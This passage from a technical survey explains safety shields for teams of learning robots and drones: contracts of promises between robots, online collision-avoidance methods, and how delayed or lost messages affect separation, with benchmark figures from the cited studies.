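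However, the car behind has a shield that keeps it from hitting anyone. If the designer of the middle car may assume this, they can remove being hit from behind from that car's model, and a local shield exists. Human drivers also rely on the driver behind not to hit them.

### The proof rule and the order

Let φᵢ be the promise of robot i, with the robots in a fixed order from 1 to n. For each robot i, the rule has three steps:

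1. In the model of the team, keep only the actions that a shield for the promises φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ would allow.
2. Reduce the model to the variables that robot i observes.
3. Solve the safety game for φᵢ in the reduced model, treating everything robot i doesn't control as an opponent.

If every robot gets a shield this way, the team keeps all the promises. Robot 1's shield ensures φ₁ whatever the other robots do. Robot 2's shield ensures φ₂ as long as φ₁ holds, which robot 1's shield guarantees, and so on up to robot n. In practice, the designer doesn't have to build the full model. For the platoon, the designer can write the small model directly and leave out crashes from behind.

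Several states of the team can look the same to one robot, so the second step counts an observation as safe only if every state that matches it is safe. Suppose only (1, 1) is unsafe, as in the earlier example with two robots, and each robot sees only its own choice. Robot 1 cannot treat its own choice of 1 as safe just because (1, 0) is safe, since (1, 1) matches the same observation.

The order prevents circular reasoning. Suppose both robots promise that (1, 1) will never happen, and each shield relies on the other robot's promise. Each robot's model then contains no move to (1, 1), so both shields allow 1 and both robots can choose it. Each shield is correct under its assumption, but neither makes the other's assumption true. With an order, robot 1 can't rely on robot 2's promise and must always choose 0, which leaves robot 2 free to choose either value.

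### Hours against seconds

If speeds change in steps of 2 m/s and gaps are whole metres, one car has about 50,000 possible observations. Three cars have about 160 million joint states and ten have about 6 × 10³², but the local game stays the same size however long the platoon is.

Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a centralized shield for three cars, two of them controlled. They stopped the program after 12 hours, when it had completed less than 3% of the work. At that rate, it would have needed more than 16 days. They then lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres. The centralized shield for this smaller problem took 78 minutes to compute, and the local shields took 3 seconds.

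Computing a local shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds. The nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten observe the same kinds of variables and obey the same rule, so one shield could serve them all.

The local shields are more cautious than a centralized one because each must keep its car safe even if the car in front brakes. A centralized shield would have both cars' commands, so it could let a car close up while the car in front is accelerating.

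### Promises that the team's rule does not contain

In the platoon, the promises are parts of the team's rule. Brorholt and colleagues' second case study, a simulated chemical plant, needs additional promises. Ten production units each have a storage tank, and two consumers draw from units 9 and 10. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the tanks of units 9 and 10 must never run empty. Every half second, each unit opens or closes its three inflows, but it can't stop material from flowing out. It observes only a shared timer and the level of its own tank.

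Unit 9 can't guarantee by itself that its tank won't run empty, because its one external supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. It has to rely on the units that feed it. The designers therefore made every unit promise to keep its tank from running empty, although the team's rule requires this only of units 9 and 10. Units 1 to 3 can keep the promise with external supplies alone, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down the network.

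The program had to compute only two kinds of shield, one for units with a single outflow and one for units with two. Both together took less than a second, while a centralized shield for the plant would have been infeasible to compute.

### Certifying promises that depend on each other

An order doesn't always exist. If four drones fly round a holding pattern and each relies on the one behind not to hit it, no drone can come first. Adalat and colleagues allow such circles by checking all the promises together:

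1. Translate each promise into a safety automaton and combine the automata with the model of the environment. A state (s, q₁, …, qₙ) of this product contains the state s of the environment and the current state of each automaton.
2. Delete every product state in which an automaton is in its error state.
3. Delete every state that has no Cartesian set of joint actions whose outcomes all stay within the remaining states.
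4. Repeat the third step until nothing changes.

The contract passes if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the team's rule. In each remaining state, the program chooses one of the Cartesian sets, preferring sets whose lists contain the most actions in total. Each robot's list then becomes its local shield. To use the shields without communication, each robot must be able to work out its own list from the contract and its observations, but it doesn't need the other robots' lists.

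This circular reasoning is sound because the program checks every combination of allowed actions against every promise. If both robots promise to prevent (1, 1), the program can't put 1 on both robots' lists, because the allowed combinations would then include (1, 1).

Suppose (1, 0) gives the team the most reward, but separate cautious shields rule it out. The designer can add the promise that robot 2 always chooses 0, written G (p₂ = 0), and require nothing of robot 1. This promise alone implies that (1, 1) never happens. The largest Cartesian set that satisfies it gives robot 1 the list {0, 1} and robot 2 the list {0}, so (1, 0) is available again.

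The contract still excludes (0, 1), and in this state it has the same effect as a split that gives robot 1 right of way. The designer can choose the promise to suit the task, which the splitting algorithm cannot do. If the robots share a clock, promises can also rotate the right of way. For example, robot 2 can promise to choose 0 on even steps, and robot 1 can promise to choose 0 on odd steps.

### Holding a door for a teammate

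Pressure Plate is the benchmark mentioned earlier in which two robots stand on plates to hold doors open for a third on its way to a goal. Adalat and colleagues call them the holders and the runner. For each door k, the rule is:

G ((¬goal ∧ beyondₖ) → returnₖ)

Here beyondₖ means that the runner is in or past the doorway, and returnₖ means that it has an open route back.

In the certified contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, and the runner promises to obey the rule. Once a holder is on its plate, its shield removes the moves that would take it off, so the runner's shield can let the runner through the door.

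The contract doesn't require the holders to go to their plates, so they have to learn to do that from rewards. If they never go, the doors stay closed and nobody breaks a promise. If a drone made a similar promise to hold its position until a teammate returns, it might run out of power first.

### How large the joint check gets

A single joint action counts as a Cartesian set, so the check is a centralized safety game with the promises as its rule. The robots need no central controller during operation, but the check still requires central computation. Promises of the form "always p" barely enlarge the product, because their automata have only one safe state. A promise with a ten-step deadline can make the product about ten times larger.

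The number of robots matters more. On the 7 × 4 grid of Pressure Plate, three robots can occupy at most 19,656 combinations of cells, and a fourth would multiply this by 25. Adalat and colleagues tested the method on small teams:

| Benchmark | Controlled robots | Size | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | Speeds 0 to 2, gaps up to 20 | 12,001 | 22 |
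| Connector (laying routes) | 2 | 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | 7 × 3 grid | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | 7 × 4 grid | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | 3 columns of shelves | 1,369 | 16 |

The paper on the joint check doesn't report the number of product states or how long certification took. Its platoon has three cars with a narrow range of speeds, while the ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues handled ten cars with speeds of up to 20 m/s. The ordered method is therefore the better choice for a large drone team wherever an order exists. The joint check suits two or three drones that depend on each other better.

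The joint check recovers coordinated behaviour. In the benchmarks where ordinary separate shields exist, teams with contract shields earned more reward than teams with separate shields, and their results came close to those of a centrally controlled team with a centralized shield.

### Finding the promises

Brorholt and colleagues wrote their promises by hand and say that finding them is "an art". They suggest that a program might learn promises by trial and error, for instance with a genetic algorithm.

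Adalat and colleagues automate part of the search. Their program tries a limited list of short formulas, mostly of the form "always p" or "p at the next step", and keeps the contracts that pass certification. People still have to supply the propositions. In the warehouse benchmark, for example, one proposition is false when an unloaded robot stays in the way of a robot carrying a requested shelf. The search would be much harder for a program that starts with only positions and speeds.

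The list also grows quickly with the number of robots. With 64 possible promises per robot, there are 4,096 contracts for two robots, 262,144 for three and almost 17 million for four. If the list contains no suitable contract, a longer list might contain one.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, find contracts for two robots by negotiation. In their example, robot 1 has to keep collecting material from a cell in a factory, which is impossible if robot 2 stays there forever. The program works out that robot 1 needs robot 2 to always leave the cell eventually. It does the same for robot 2's needs, then checks whether each robot can meet the other's needs as well as its own goal. If not, it tightens both robots' goals to exclude the conflict and tries again.

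The negotiation always ends, and it finds a contract whenever the two robots can reach their goals together. Anand and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one, agnes, on 120 simulated mazes. Their program correctly found that 1.67% of the problems had no solution. Agnes reported no solution for 36.67% and failed to finish within five minutes on another 13.34%. When agnes succeeded, it was usually faster. The new method still searches a graph of both robots' positions, so it still faces the growth of the joint game.

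Let A be what a robot assumes about the other, G its own promise and Φ its own goal. Anand and colleagues require each robot to satisfy G ∧ (A → Φ), so it must keep its promise whatever the other does, and relies on the other only for its own goal. The weaker requirement A → (G ∧ Φ) is true whenever A is false, so if both robots break their promises, both still meet it. This matters because the promises include things that must happen eventually. Under the weaker requirement, two drones at opposite ends of a passage could each promise to make way if the other does, and then hover there forever.

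The contracts between vertihubs in Bharadwaj and colleagues' air-traffic design have the first form. A designer who reuses them should also require each vertihub to keep its promises unconditionally. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose numbers in these contracts, such as how long a vertihub may keep an aircraft waiting, by hand. The right values depend on the layout, because a vertihub with many neighbours may be unable to let aircraft through quickly. If synthesis fails with one set of values, another may still work.

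### Promises that suit drones

These studies tested promises on simulated cars, tanks, aircraft traffic and grid robots, but not on drones. However, aviation already has rules that would make good promises.

The simplest promise is to stay in an altitude layer. Suppose the minimum vertical separation is 4 metres and each drone's height estimate can be wrong by half a metre. If each drone promises to stay in its layer according to its own estimate, and the layers are at least 5 metres apart, drones in different layers will stay at least 4 metres apart. Each drone can keep this promise without relying on drones in other layers, so the designer has to solve only a small game over height and vertical speed. Each drone must be able to keep its promise in the strongest gust the model allows. Drones in the same layer, or on their way to another one, need additional promises.

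Drones in a one-way corridor form a platoon. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (Aloor and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes dedicated corridors as one of the most common proposals for fitting new air traffic into existing airspace. *Decentralized autonomous traffic management through corridor networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026) demonstrates dozens of autonomous aircraft coordinating using only their observations of nearby traffic.

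A promise about braking can reduce the following distance drones need in a corridor. Suppose two drones fly one behind the other at 5 m/s, decide every half second, and can brake at 4 m/s². If the leader might stop instantly, the follower needs a gap of 5.625 metres plus the minimum separation before it may coast for another period. If the leader promises never to brake harder than 4 m/s², it will travel at least 3.125 metres before stopping, so the gap can shrink to 2.5 metres plus the minimum separation.

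This promise also makes the reasoning circular, because the drone behind relies on the one in front not to brake too hard, and the one in front relies on the one behind not to hit it. The designer would have to certify the two promises together or first prove that the braking limit holds. The limit could also prevent the front drone from avoiding an unexpected obstacle.

Where two corridors cross, one can have right of way. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) proposes managing such crossings with scheduling protocols from Ethernet networks and operating systems, while each aircraft adjusts its own speed and timing.

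Suppose the crossing is 10 metres long and a drone without right of way approaches at 5 m/s. Once it is less than 5.625 metres away, it can't coast for another period and still stop in time, so it must decide whether to cross. Reaching and clearing the crossing takes up to 3.125 seconds, so it may go ahead only if no drone in the other corridor is within about 15.6 metres of the crossing, plus a safety margin. This assumes that drones in the other corridor fly no faster than 5 m/s, so even drones with right of way have to promise to obey a speed limit.

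### When a robot breaks its promise

A robot with a working shield can still break its promise if a motor fails, its model is wrong or a gust exceeds the assumed limit. With an ordered contract, a broken promise affects only the robots later in the order. If car 5 in the platoon breaks its promise, cars 6 onward lose their guarantee, but the proof for cars 1 to 4 still holds because it never relied on car 5. With a jointly certified contract, every robot can lose its guarantee at once.

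In Pressure Plate, if a holder left its plate while the runner was past the door, the runner would immediately lose its way back and could do nothing to prevent the violation.

The automata that certify promises can also help detect broken ones. Each drone can run its teammates' promise automata on what it observes and raise an alarm when one reaches its error state. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for a single learner that also repairs the specification. When a checker detects a broken assumption, a program revises the assumptions and guarantees and computes a new shield. The method worked in the video game Seaquest, but repairs can be slow when the specification is large, and extending it to several robots remains a long-term goal.

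A drone at 5 m/s covers 10 metres during a two-second repair, so the team needs a fallback prepared in advance. The designer can compute a second shield for each drone that treats a teammate with a broken promise as an opponent. To make sure the drone is in this shield's winning region, the designer can treat the broken promise as a possible move of the environment, as with a failure of the central computer. The drones then have to fly farther apart throughout normal flight. For Pressure Plate, the same precaution would keep the runner out of the doorways, a restriction the promises were meant to remove. The designer therefore has to decide which promises are reliable enough for a drone's safety to depend on.

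## Computing shields while the robots are moving

Most of the shields described so far are computed before take-off, and much of that work covers situations that never occur. Drones on a large site, for example, spend most of a flight too far apart to collide. An online method calculates a correction only when robots come near each other. This avoids the exponential computation needed to prepare a joint game in advance, but the calculation must finish before the robots meet.

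### Correcting paths on board each robot

Raju and colleagues give every robot an enforcer, a program that can change only that robot's path. Two robots are in the same communication group if they are within a set distance of each other or are linked by a chain of such neighbours. Robots in a group send each other their planned moves for the next ℓ steps and flags that determine their priorities. Each robot needs information only from its own group, so the method works only for rules, such as collision avoidance, that hold for the whole team whenever they hold within every group.

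When plans conflict, the robot with the lowest priority changes its path first. Its enforcer builds a graph in which each node is a cell at a given time step, and removes every move out of a node that a higher-priority robot occupies. It then searches for a path to the robot's destination that is at most k steps longer than the shortest one.

In one example, a blue robot plans to move three cells left and a green robot three cells down, which would put both in the same cell after two steps. Blue has lower priority, so it instead moves left, up, left, left and down. It passes behind green and arrives two steps late.

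If no such path exists, the robot takes any safe step. If there is no safe step either, it heads for the nearest free cell, and the robots in its way must each move one cell along the same route. Any robot except the one with the highest priority may have to make way.

With fixed priorities, one robot could hold up another forever. A robot that reaches its destination therefore drops in priority below the neighbours that have not yet reached theirs. Every robot eventually gets the highest priority and can then finish its plan unchanged. Raju and colleagues prove that a robot in a team of n deviates from its plan for at most n²ℓ steps. For 50 robots and ℓ = 10, this is 25,000 steps, or about three and a half hours at half a second per step. The bound rules out permanent blocking, but it is much longer than a drone can fly on one battery.

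The safety proof assumes that every robot can wait in its cell, which a fast-moving drone cannot do. The rule used in the tests also lets two robots swap cells, so a designer would have to forbid swaps separately.

A learned policy poses another problem because it usually picks one action at a time and has no plan to share. The designer could simulate the policy ℓ steps ahead, but the prediction may be wrong as soon as a neighbour changes course. Raju and colleagues used random paths in their timing tests and did not test learned policies.

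### Are a few seconds fast enough?

With ℓ and k fixed, the time for one search grows linearly with the number of robots, n. A robot may have to search up to n times because each correction can create a new conflict, so the worst-case time is quadratic in n. A centralized game for 30 robots on a 50 × 50 grid would have about 10²⁸² states.

Raju and colleagues measured these times for each detected collision, using Python on a laptop processor:

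| Robots | Steps exchanged (ℓ) | Best case in seconds | Worst case in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.42 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.29 | 25.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.67 | 83.5 |

The paper's summary gives a time of a few seconds per robot for 50 robots on a 50 × 50 grid. This refers to a single correction, which takes 1.67 seconds. If all 50 robots interfere with each other, they correct their paths one after another, which takes 83.5 seconds in total.

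Suppose each step lasts half a second, so ten steps cover 5 seconds. A correction that takes 1.67 seconds then leaves enough time to brake from 5 m/s at 4 m/s², which takes 1.25 seconds. The worst-case correction for 50 robots would fit only if each step lasted more than 8 seconds. For five robots, the worst-case correction takes 1 second, which together with the braking time just fits into the 2.5 seconds covered by five steps.

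At these speeds, the method suits groups of about five drones but not groups of 20. Compiled code could be much faster, although a small drone's computer may be slower than a laptop. The robots in the tests exchanged plans through shared memory, so the times exclude radio delays.

### Checking that the team can still stop

Model predictive shielding needs less calculation because it checks one fixed escape manoeuvre instead of searching for a new path. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes it for a single robot. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking and then hovering. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the robot safely to rest from there within a set number of steps. At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's next action followed by the backup policy. If the action leads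 to a recoverable state, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for that step.

The method needs no grid, but it can be more cautious than a safety game. In the earlier example of a drone 7 m from a fence, if the policy chose to accelerate, the shield would make the drone brake, even though coasting would also be safe. If a drone can avoid a wall only by swerving, and its backup policy only brakes, the method treats its state as irrecoverable.

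A designer could treat a whole team as one large robot, but then every drone would brake whenever one had to. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, extend the method to switch only some of the robots. Multi-agent model predictive shielding (MAMPS) works as follows in each step:

1. Simulate one step in which every robot follows its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, simulate all the robots' backup policies and find the robots that would not come to rest safely.
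3. If there are any, switch them to their backup policies for the first step and simulate again.
4. Stop when every robot can recover. If some can't but there are no further robots to switch, use the backup policy for the whole team.

In the paper's example, three robots drive side by side and the middle one heads for an obstacle. The first round of the search makes the middle robot brake. The robot on the right would then hit it, so the second round makes the right robot brake too. The left robot continues with its learned policy. Trying every combination of policies would take up to 2ⁿ simulations for n robots, while this search needs at most n + 1. The search may brake more robots than necessary because it never switches a robot back to its learned policy within a step.

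The safety proof holds for an unlimited time. If the current state is recoverable, the whole team can follow its backup policies for one step and still be in a recoverable state. The shield therefore always has a safe choice, however bad the learned policies are.

The proof requires that the dynamics are known and deterministic, that full information about every robot and obstacle is available, and that the robots start at rest in a safe state. Unpredictable gusts violate the first condition. MAMPS also has to simulate all the learned policies together, so it is a centralized shield even though it isn't computed in advance.

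Zhang, Bastani and Kumar tested MAMPS in simulation with three or four robots and three or four obstacles. The robots could brake from top speed in 3 seconds, and the recovery check covered exactly that time in 120 steps. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policies alone kept robots safe in less than half of the cases, although training had penalized collisions. With MAMPS, no robot collided in 500 episodes. Robots also reached their goals far more often than with the shield that brakes the whole team, in many cases by a factor of about ten. Teams of three reached their goals almost as often as without a shield, but teams of four did so much less often, probably because the robots had to brake for each other more. The paper gives no computation times.

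A better backup policy could reduce this loss. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the braking action with a short plan that makes progress towards the goal. Every state in the plan must be recoverable by braking, so the safety proof still holds. Across 13 benchmarks with a single robot, the shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and returns were 29% higher. However, planning time grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and a team has more joint actions to consider at each step. Four drones with five actions each have about 10¹⁴ possible five-step plans.

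### Shields that merge and split

The dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues remove the fixed borders that delay robots under factored shields. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. At every step, a program groups robots that are close together and computes a joint shield for each new group. When the robots move apart, their joint shield splits. If a group does not change, its shield stays in use until it expires or a robot is about to leave the area it covers.

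The time needed to compute a merged shield still grows exponentially with the number of robots in it, so the calculation is slowest when the robots are most crowded. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all the robots gather in one place, the shields merge into a single centralized shield.

Brorholt and colleagues object that looking k steps ahead does not guarantee safety indefinitely. As with action projection, a drone can be inside the fence after k steps but have too little room to stop.

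For a fixed fence, the designer can solve this by looking ahead for at least the longest braking time. Other dangers develop more slowly. If a drone flies too far to return on its remaining charge, it may not break a rule about where it must land until five minutes, or 600 half-second steps, later.

MAMPS avoids the problem by requiring every simulated escape to end with the robots at rest, where they can stay safe. This would not help with the battery rule unless the backup policy flew the drone to a landing site. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses a learned function to estimate the danger beyond the end of the simulation. The estimate may be wrong, so it can't replace a proof.

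Dynamic shields can also use a neural network that learns the robots' dynamics early in training. Because these dynamics are learned, Xiao and colleagues claim safety only with high probability. The robots collect the training data by acting at random, which drones should do in a simulator. Heck and colleagues point out that learned models can support provable safety if their accuracy is formally guaranteed.

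### Learned decisions inside a planner

*Learning-'N-Flying* (Rodionova, Pant and colleagues, 2021) uses learning to speed up collision avoidance itself. Each drone first plans its own mission without considering the others. It can deviate from its path within a surrounding tube of space without failing the mission. Drones in communication range compare the next 4 seconds of their paths. If two paths conflict, a neural network selects, for each tenth of a second, which of the three axes the drones should separate along and which drone should be on which side.

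An optimizer then looks for a path that follows these decisions, respects the drone's physical limits and stays in the tube. The lower-priority drone changes its path first, and the other drone changes its path only if the first change is not enough. If the drones would still come too close, the program tries the network's next most likely decisions.

Finding the best decisions exactly took 33 to 99 seconds on average, while the learned method took less than 10 milliseconds. In 10,000 simulated conflicts with the narrowest tubes, the learned method separated 99.9% of the pairs, compared with 31% when the program made the decisions at random. With wider tubes, it separated every pair.

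Rodionova and colleagues prove that if the optimizer meets all of its separation constraints, the new paths are far enough apart and stay in the tubes. They do not prove that the optimizer will always succeed, and the method has no backup policy known to be safe when it fails.

For larger groups, the method resolves conflicts pair by pair. After resolving each conflict, it shrinks the two drones' tubes so that later corrections can't bring the drones back together. This takes at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds for n drones, or 1,225 for 50, but a tube can shrink to nothing. With 70 simulated drones in a one-metre cube, the method resolved 91.5% of conflicts with narrow tubes and 98.7% with wider ones. For 50 drones, it took 211 milliseconds on average, about twice the 100 milliseconds between control commands. The only real flights used two Crazyflies.

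Learned traffic policies can reduce how often drones need such corrections. In the simulated corridor networks of Aloor and colleagues, aircraft needed separate action less than 5% of the time to keep their distance, even in congested traffic. Their 2026 paper recommends adding a safety filter independent of the learned policy, because the policy does not guarantee separation. The filter would rarely have to act, but it would still have to be fast enough when traffic is heavy.

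### Barrier functions learned on eight drones

A control barrier function h gives every state x a number, which is zero or more inside a chosen safe set. It is valid if, in every state, the robot has some command u for which

(∂h/∂x) F(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here F describes how the state changes under the command, so the first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h, and α(0) = 0. While h is large it may decrease, but when h reaches zero the robot has a command that keeps h from decreasing further. A robot that starts in the safe set can therefore stay there.

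Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, extend the idea to swarms. Each drone applies the same function to itself and the neighbours within its sensing range, so a drone's calculation does not grow with the size of the swarm. They prove that a single valid function of this kind keeps a swarm of any size safe. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, proved this only for a fixed number of robots.

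The proof does not show that a trained network is a valid barrier function, and the paper calls the network a "candidate". Training rewards the network for meeting the condition in simulated states, so a swarm could still reach a state where the condition fails. The method also trains a controller together with the barrier function, whereas a shield can protect any learned policy.

Zhang, So and colleagues trained the system on eight simulated robots and tested it on more than 1,000 in environments without obstacles. In crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, its success rate was over 95%, compared with about 20% for the earlier version. With more complex, nonlinear dynamics, it was over 55%, compared with less than 10%. Eight real Crazyflie quadrotors also swapped positions in the air and landed on moving targets without colliding.

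MIT (2025) announced that the method "can guarantee their safe operation" and scales to thousands of drones in simulation. The guarantee holds only if the barrier function is valid, which nobody has proved for the trained network. The simulations show that the behaviour often carries over to bigger swarms, but they can't rule out collisions.

### When the calculation takes too long

The safety margin of an online shield must account for the shield's computing time. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 5 m/s, and both brake at 4 m/s² once the calculation ends, each needs 3.125 m to stop plus the distance it covers during the calculation. The table gives the total for both drones, and the designer must add the minimum separation to it. The computing times are averages from Rodionova and colleagues, and single-correction or worst-case times from Raju and colleagues.

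| Calculation | Time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rodionova and colleagues, one pair | 0.01 s | 6.4 m |
| Rodionova and colleagues, 50 drones | 0.21 s | 8.4 m |
| Raju and colleagues, 5 robots, worst case | 1 s | 16.3 m |
| Raju and colleagues, 50 robots, one correction | 1.67 s | 23 m |
| Raju and colleagues, 50 robots, worst case | 83.5 s | 841 m |

A safety proof needs either a proven upper limit on the shield's computation time or a safe response when time runs out. An average time is not enough, because one slow calculation can cause a crash. Bastani suggests a time-out for model predictive shielding. If the check has not finished by the deadline, the shield treats the next state as irrecoverable and uses the backup policy. This is safe because the previous check already showed that the backup policy works from the current state.

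With MAMPS, a time-out must switch the whole team to the backup policies, because the previous check showed only that the drones are safe if they all follow those policies together. If one drone brakes because its computer is late and the drone behind it continues with its learned policy, they may collide. If each drone runs its own copy of the check, a late drone must warn the others in time, and the warning could get lost. A single computer for the whole team avoids disagreements between drones, but every drone must then start its backup policy at the same moment if no command arrives.

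## When information about neighbours is late, missing or false

Messages that report a neighbour's position by radio may arrive late, get lost or contain a false position. A late position was correct when the neighbour sent it, so the shield can calculate how far the neighbour may have moved since. When messages get lost, the last position received gets older, so the shield needs a limit on its age. A false position can be wrong by any distance, so the shield needs an independent way to check it.

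### Playing the game on old observations

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, solve the safety game for a shield whose observations are up to δ steps old. The shield has the last observed state and the δ actions the robot has chosen since then, but no record of what the environment did in those steps, so several current states are possible. The shield allows an action only if the action is safe in all of them.

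Suppose a neighbour on a grid can stay where it is or move to one of the four adjoining cells in each step. It may be in any of five cells if its last observed position is one step old, and any of 13 if that position is two steps old. The robot's own moves add nothing to this uncertainty, because the shield has recorded them.

Each state of the extended game contains an observed state s and the actions a₁, …, a_d still in transit, oldest first. With five actions and a delay of three steps, each original state becomes 125 states. To keep the game manageable, the program increases the delay one step at a time and drops lost states before each increase, since a state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one. An action is allowed in (s, a₁, …, a_d) if the shield for delay d − 1 allows it in (s′, a₂, …, a_d) for every state s′ that can follow s after a₁. If no action is left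 in a state, the program also forbids the earlier choice that led to it.

When this shield replaces an action, it picks the safe action with the highest average score over the states the robot may then be in. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two scores. A state's robustness is the number of steps on the shortest path from it to an unsafe state. Its controllability is the longest delay under which the robot can still stay safe from there. A drone hovering beside a wall in still air has low robustness but unlimited controllability, because the shield can compute its exact position from its past commands. Cano Córdoba later proved that either score can exceed the other by any amount. In grid tests, however, both usually led to the same replacement, and robustness takes less computation.

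The main experiments tested cars, not drones, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one, two cars approached a crossing, and the shield controlled only one of them. The shield's model had about 1.1 million states and was built to overestimate acceleration and underestimate braking. In the other, a car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. In a third experiment, a robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child. The table gives results for shields that maximize robustness. Each step in the driving tests lasts half a second, and the grid results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

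| Delay in steps | Synthesis time, crossing | Synthesis time, pedestrians | Treasures collected on the grid | Interventions on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 13 s | 9 s | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 48 s | 34 s | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 167 s | 119 s | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The shielded car never broke its safety rule, although rounding errors in the model sometimes left the shield without a safe action. The car braked earlier when delays were longer. The shield also switched on and off repeatedly because it guarded against a worst case that usually did not happen.

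### How much delay a drone swarm tolerates

In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100 drones flying through a gap in a wall, each with a safety filter based on a barrier function. The drones take turns transmitting on one radio channel, so the time between updates from the same neighbour grows with the size of the swarm. At 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round takes half a second for 100 drones.

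The filter keeps drones 0.7 m apart, and they collide at 0.3 m, which leaves a margin of 0.4 m. Dividing this margin by the closing speed gives a rough limit on how old a position can be. The first collisions happened at closing speeds of 4 to 5.1 m/s, so the estimated limit is 78 to 100 milliseconds. In the simulations, collisions began when a round took longer than 125 to 175 milliseconds, depending on the size of the swarm. Rounds could be longer than the estimate because a position is, on average, only half a round old. With a more realistic model of measurement error, the limit on round length for 100 drones fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds.

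With 50 drones and a round of 250 milliseconds, raising the required distance between drones from 0.7 to 0.9 m increased the share that collided from 48% to 72%. The crowd in front of the gap had no room for the wider spacing, so the filter had to relax its constraints. A shield computed for the wider spacing would have to prevent such a crowd from forming.

Predicting each neighbour's current position worked better. A straight line fitted through the last four broadcasts reduced the share of colliding drones from 48% to 3%, and a small neural network reduced it to zero. But the network's errors caused a few collisions at short delays where there had been none, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues recommend using prediction only when the delay exceeds the limit. A prediction is a single estimate, while the delay-resilient shield allows for every position the neighbour could have reached. The simulated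 drones moved in two dimensions and could change velocity instantly, which makes avoidance easier than in real flight.

### Lost messages

Suppose the distance between two drones shrinks at 20 m/s, and each drone broadcasts its position ten times a second. Every message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. If no messages are lost, a position is 0.1 seconds old when it arrives and 0.2 seconds old just before the next one replaces it. Each consecutive loss adds 0.1 seconds. With a latency L, an interval T between broadcasts and k consecutive losses, the greatest age is L + (k + 1)T. After four losses it is 0.6 seconds, and the drones may be 12 m closer than when the last position received was sent.

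A drone that has its own current position only needs to allow for the neighbour's half of this distance, which is 6 m if each drone flies at up to 10 m/s. If the message also includes the neighbour's velocity, the uncertainty is much smaller. A neighbour that can accelerate by at most 4 m/s² will be within ½ × 4 × 0.6² = 0.72 m of the position predicted from its last velocity, plus any measurement error.

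| Consecutive losses | Greatest age | Possible loss of separation | Neighbour's uncertainty if it also sends velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 s | 4 m | 0.08 m |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 8 m | 0.32 m |
| 4 | 0.6 s | 12 m | 0.72 m |
| 10 | 1.2 s | 24 m | 2.88 m |

To include losses in the safety game, the designer assumes that at most K messages from a neighbour are lost in a row. The game needs a counter for these losses, like the one that limits time in a restricted zone. Whenever a message is due, the environment chooses whether it arrives. A loss raises the counter by one, an arrival resets it, and at K the environment must deliver the next message. A simpler but more cautious option is a delay-resilient shield designed for the greatest age the neighbour's information can reach. With decisions every half second, an age of 0.6 seconds rounds up to a delay of two steps.

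Message delays between aircraft have no fixed upper limit in an asynchronous network, so *Formal Guarantees of Timely Progress for Distributed Knowledge Propagation* (Paul, Patterson and Varela, 2021) proves probabilistic bounds instead, of the form "at most 5 seconds with a probability of 98%".

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) contains the best measurements from a real drone team. They flew eight quadrotors outdoors with small, low-power radios, and only about 60% of the messages arrived. The average delay was 0.3 to 0.6 seconds in the first round of flights, and the slowest message in the second round took 2.8 seconds.

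If 40% of messages are lost independently, a bound of K = 4 fails often. A run of five or more losses starts at any given message with probability 0.6 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.6%. At ten messages a second, that happens once every 16 seconds for each neighbour. Reducing this to about once an hour requires K = 10, the last row of the table. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a building blocks the signal, so even this estimate is optimistic.

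Phillips and colleagues made late messages more useful by changing their content. Each drone broadcasts a box containing every state its motion model predicts for the next 4 seconds, instead of just its position. A neighbour can use the box until those 4 seconds are over. If the box overlaps the neighbour's own, the neighbour brakes and holds its position. However, a drone that changes course abruptly can leave the box it has already announced.

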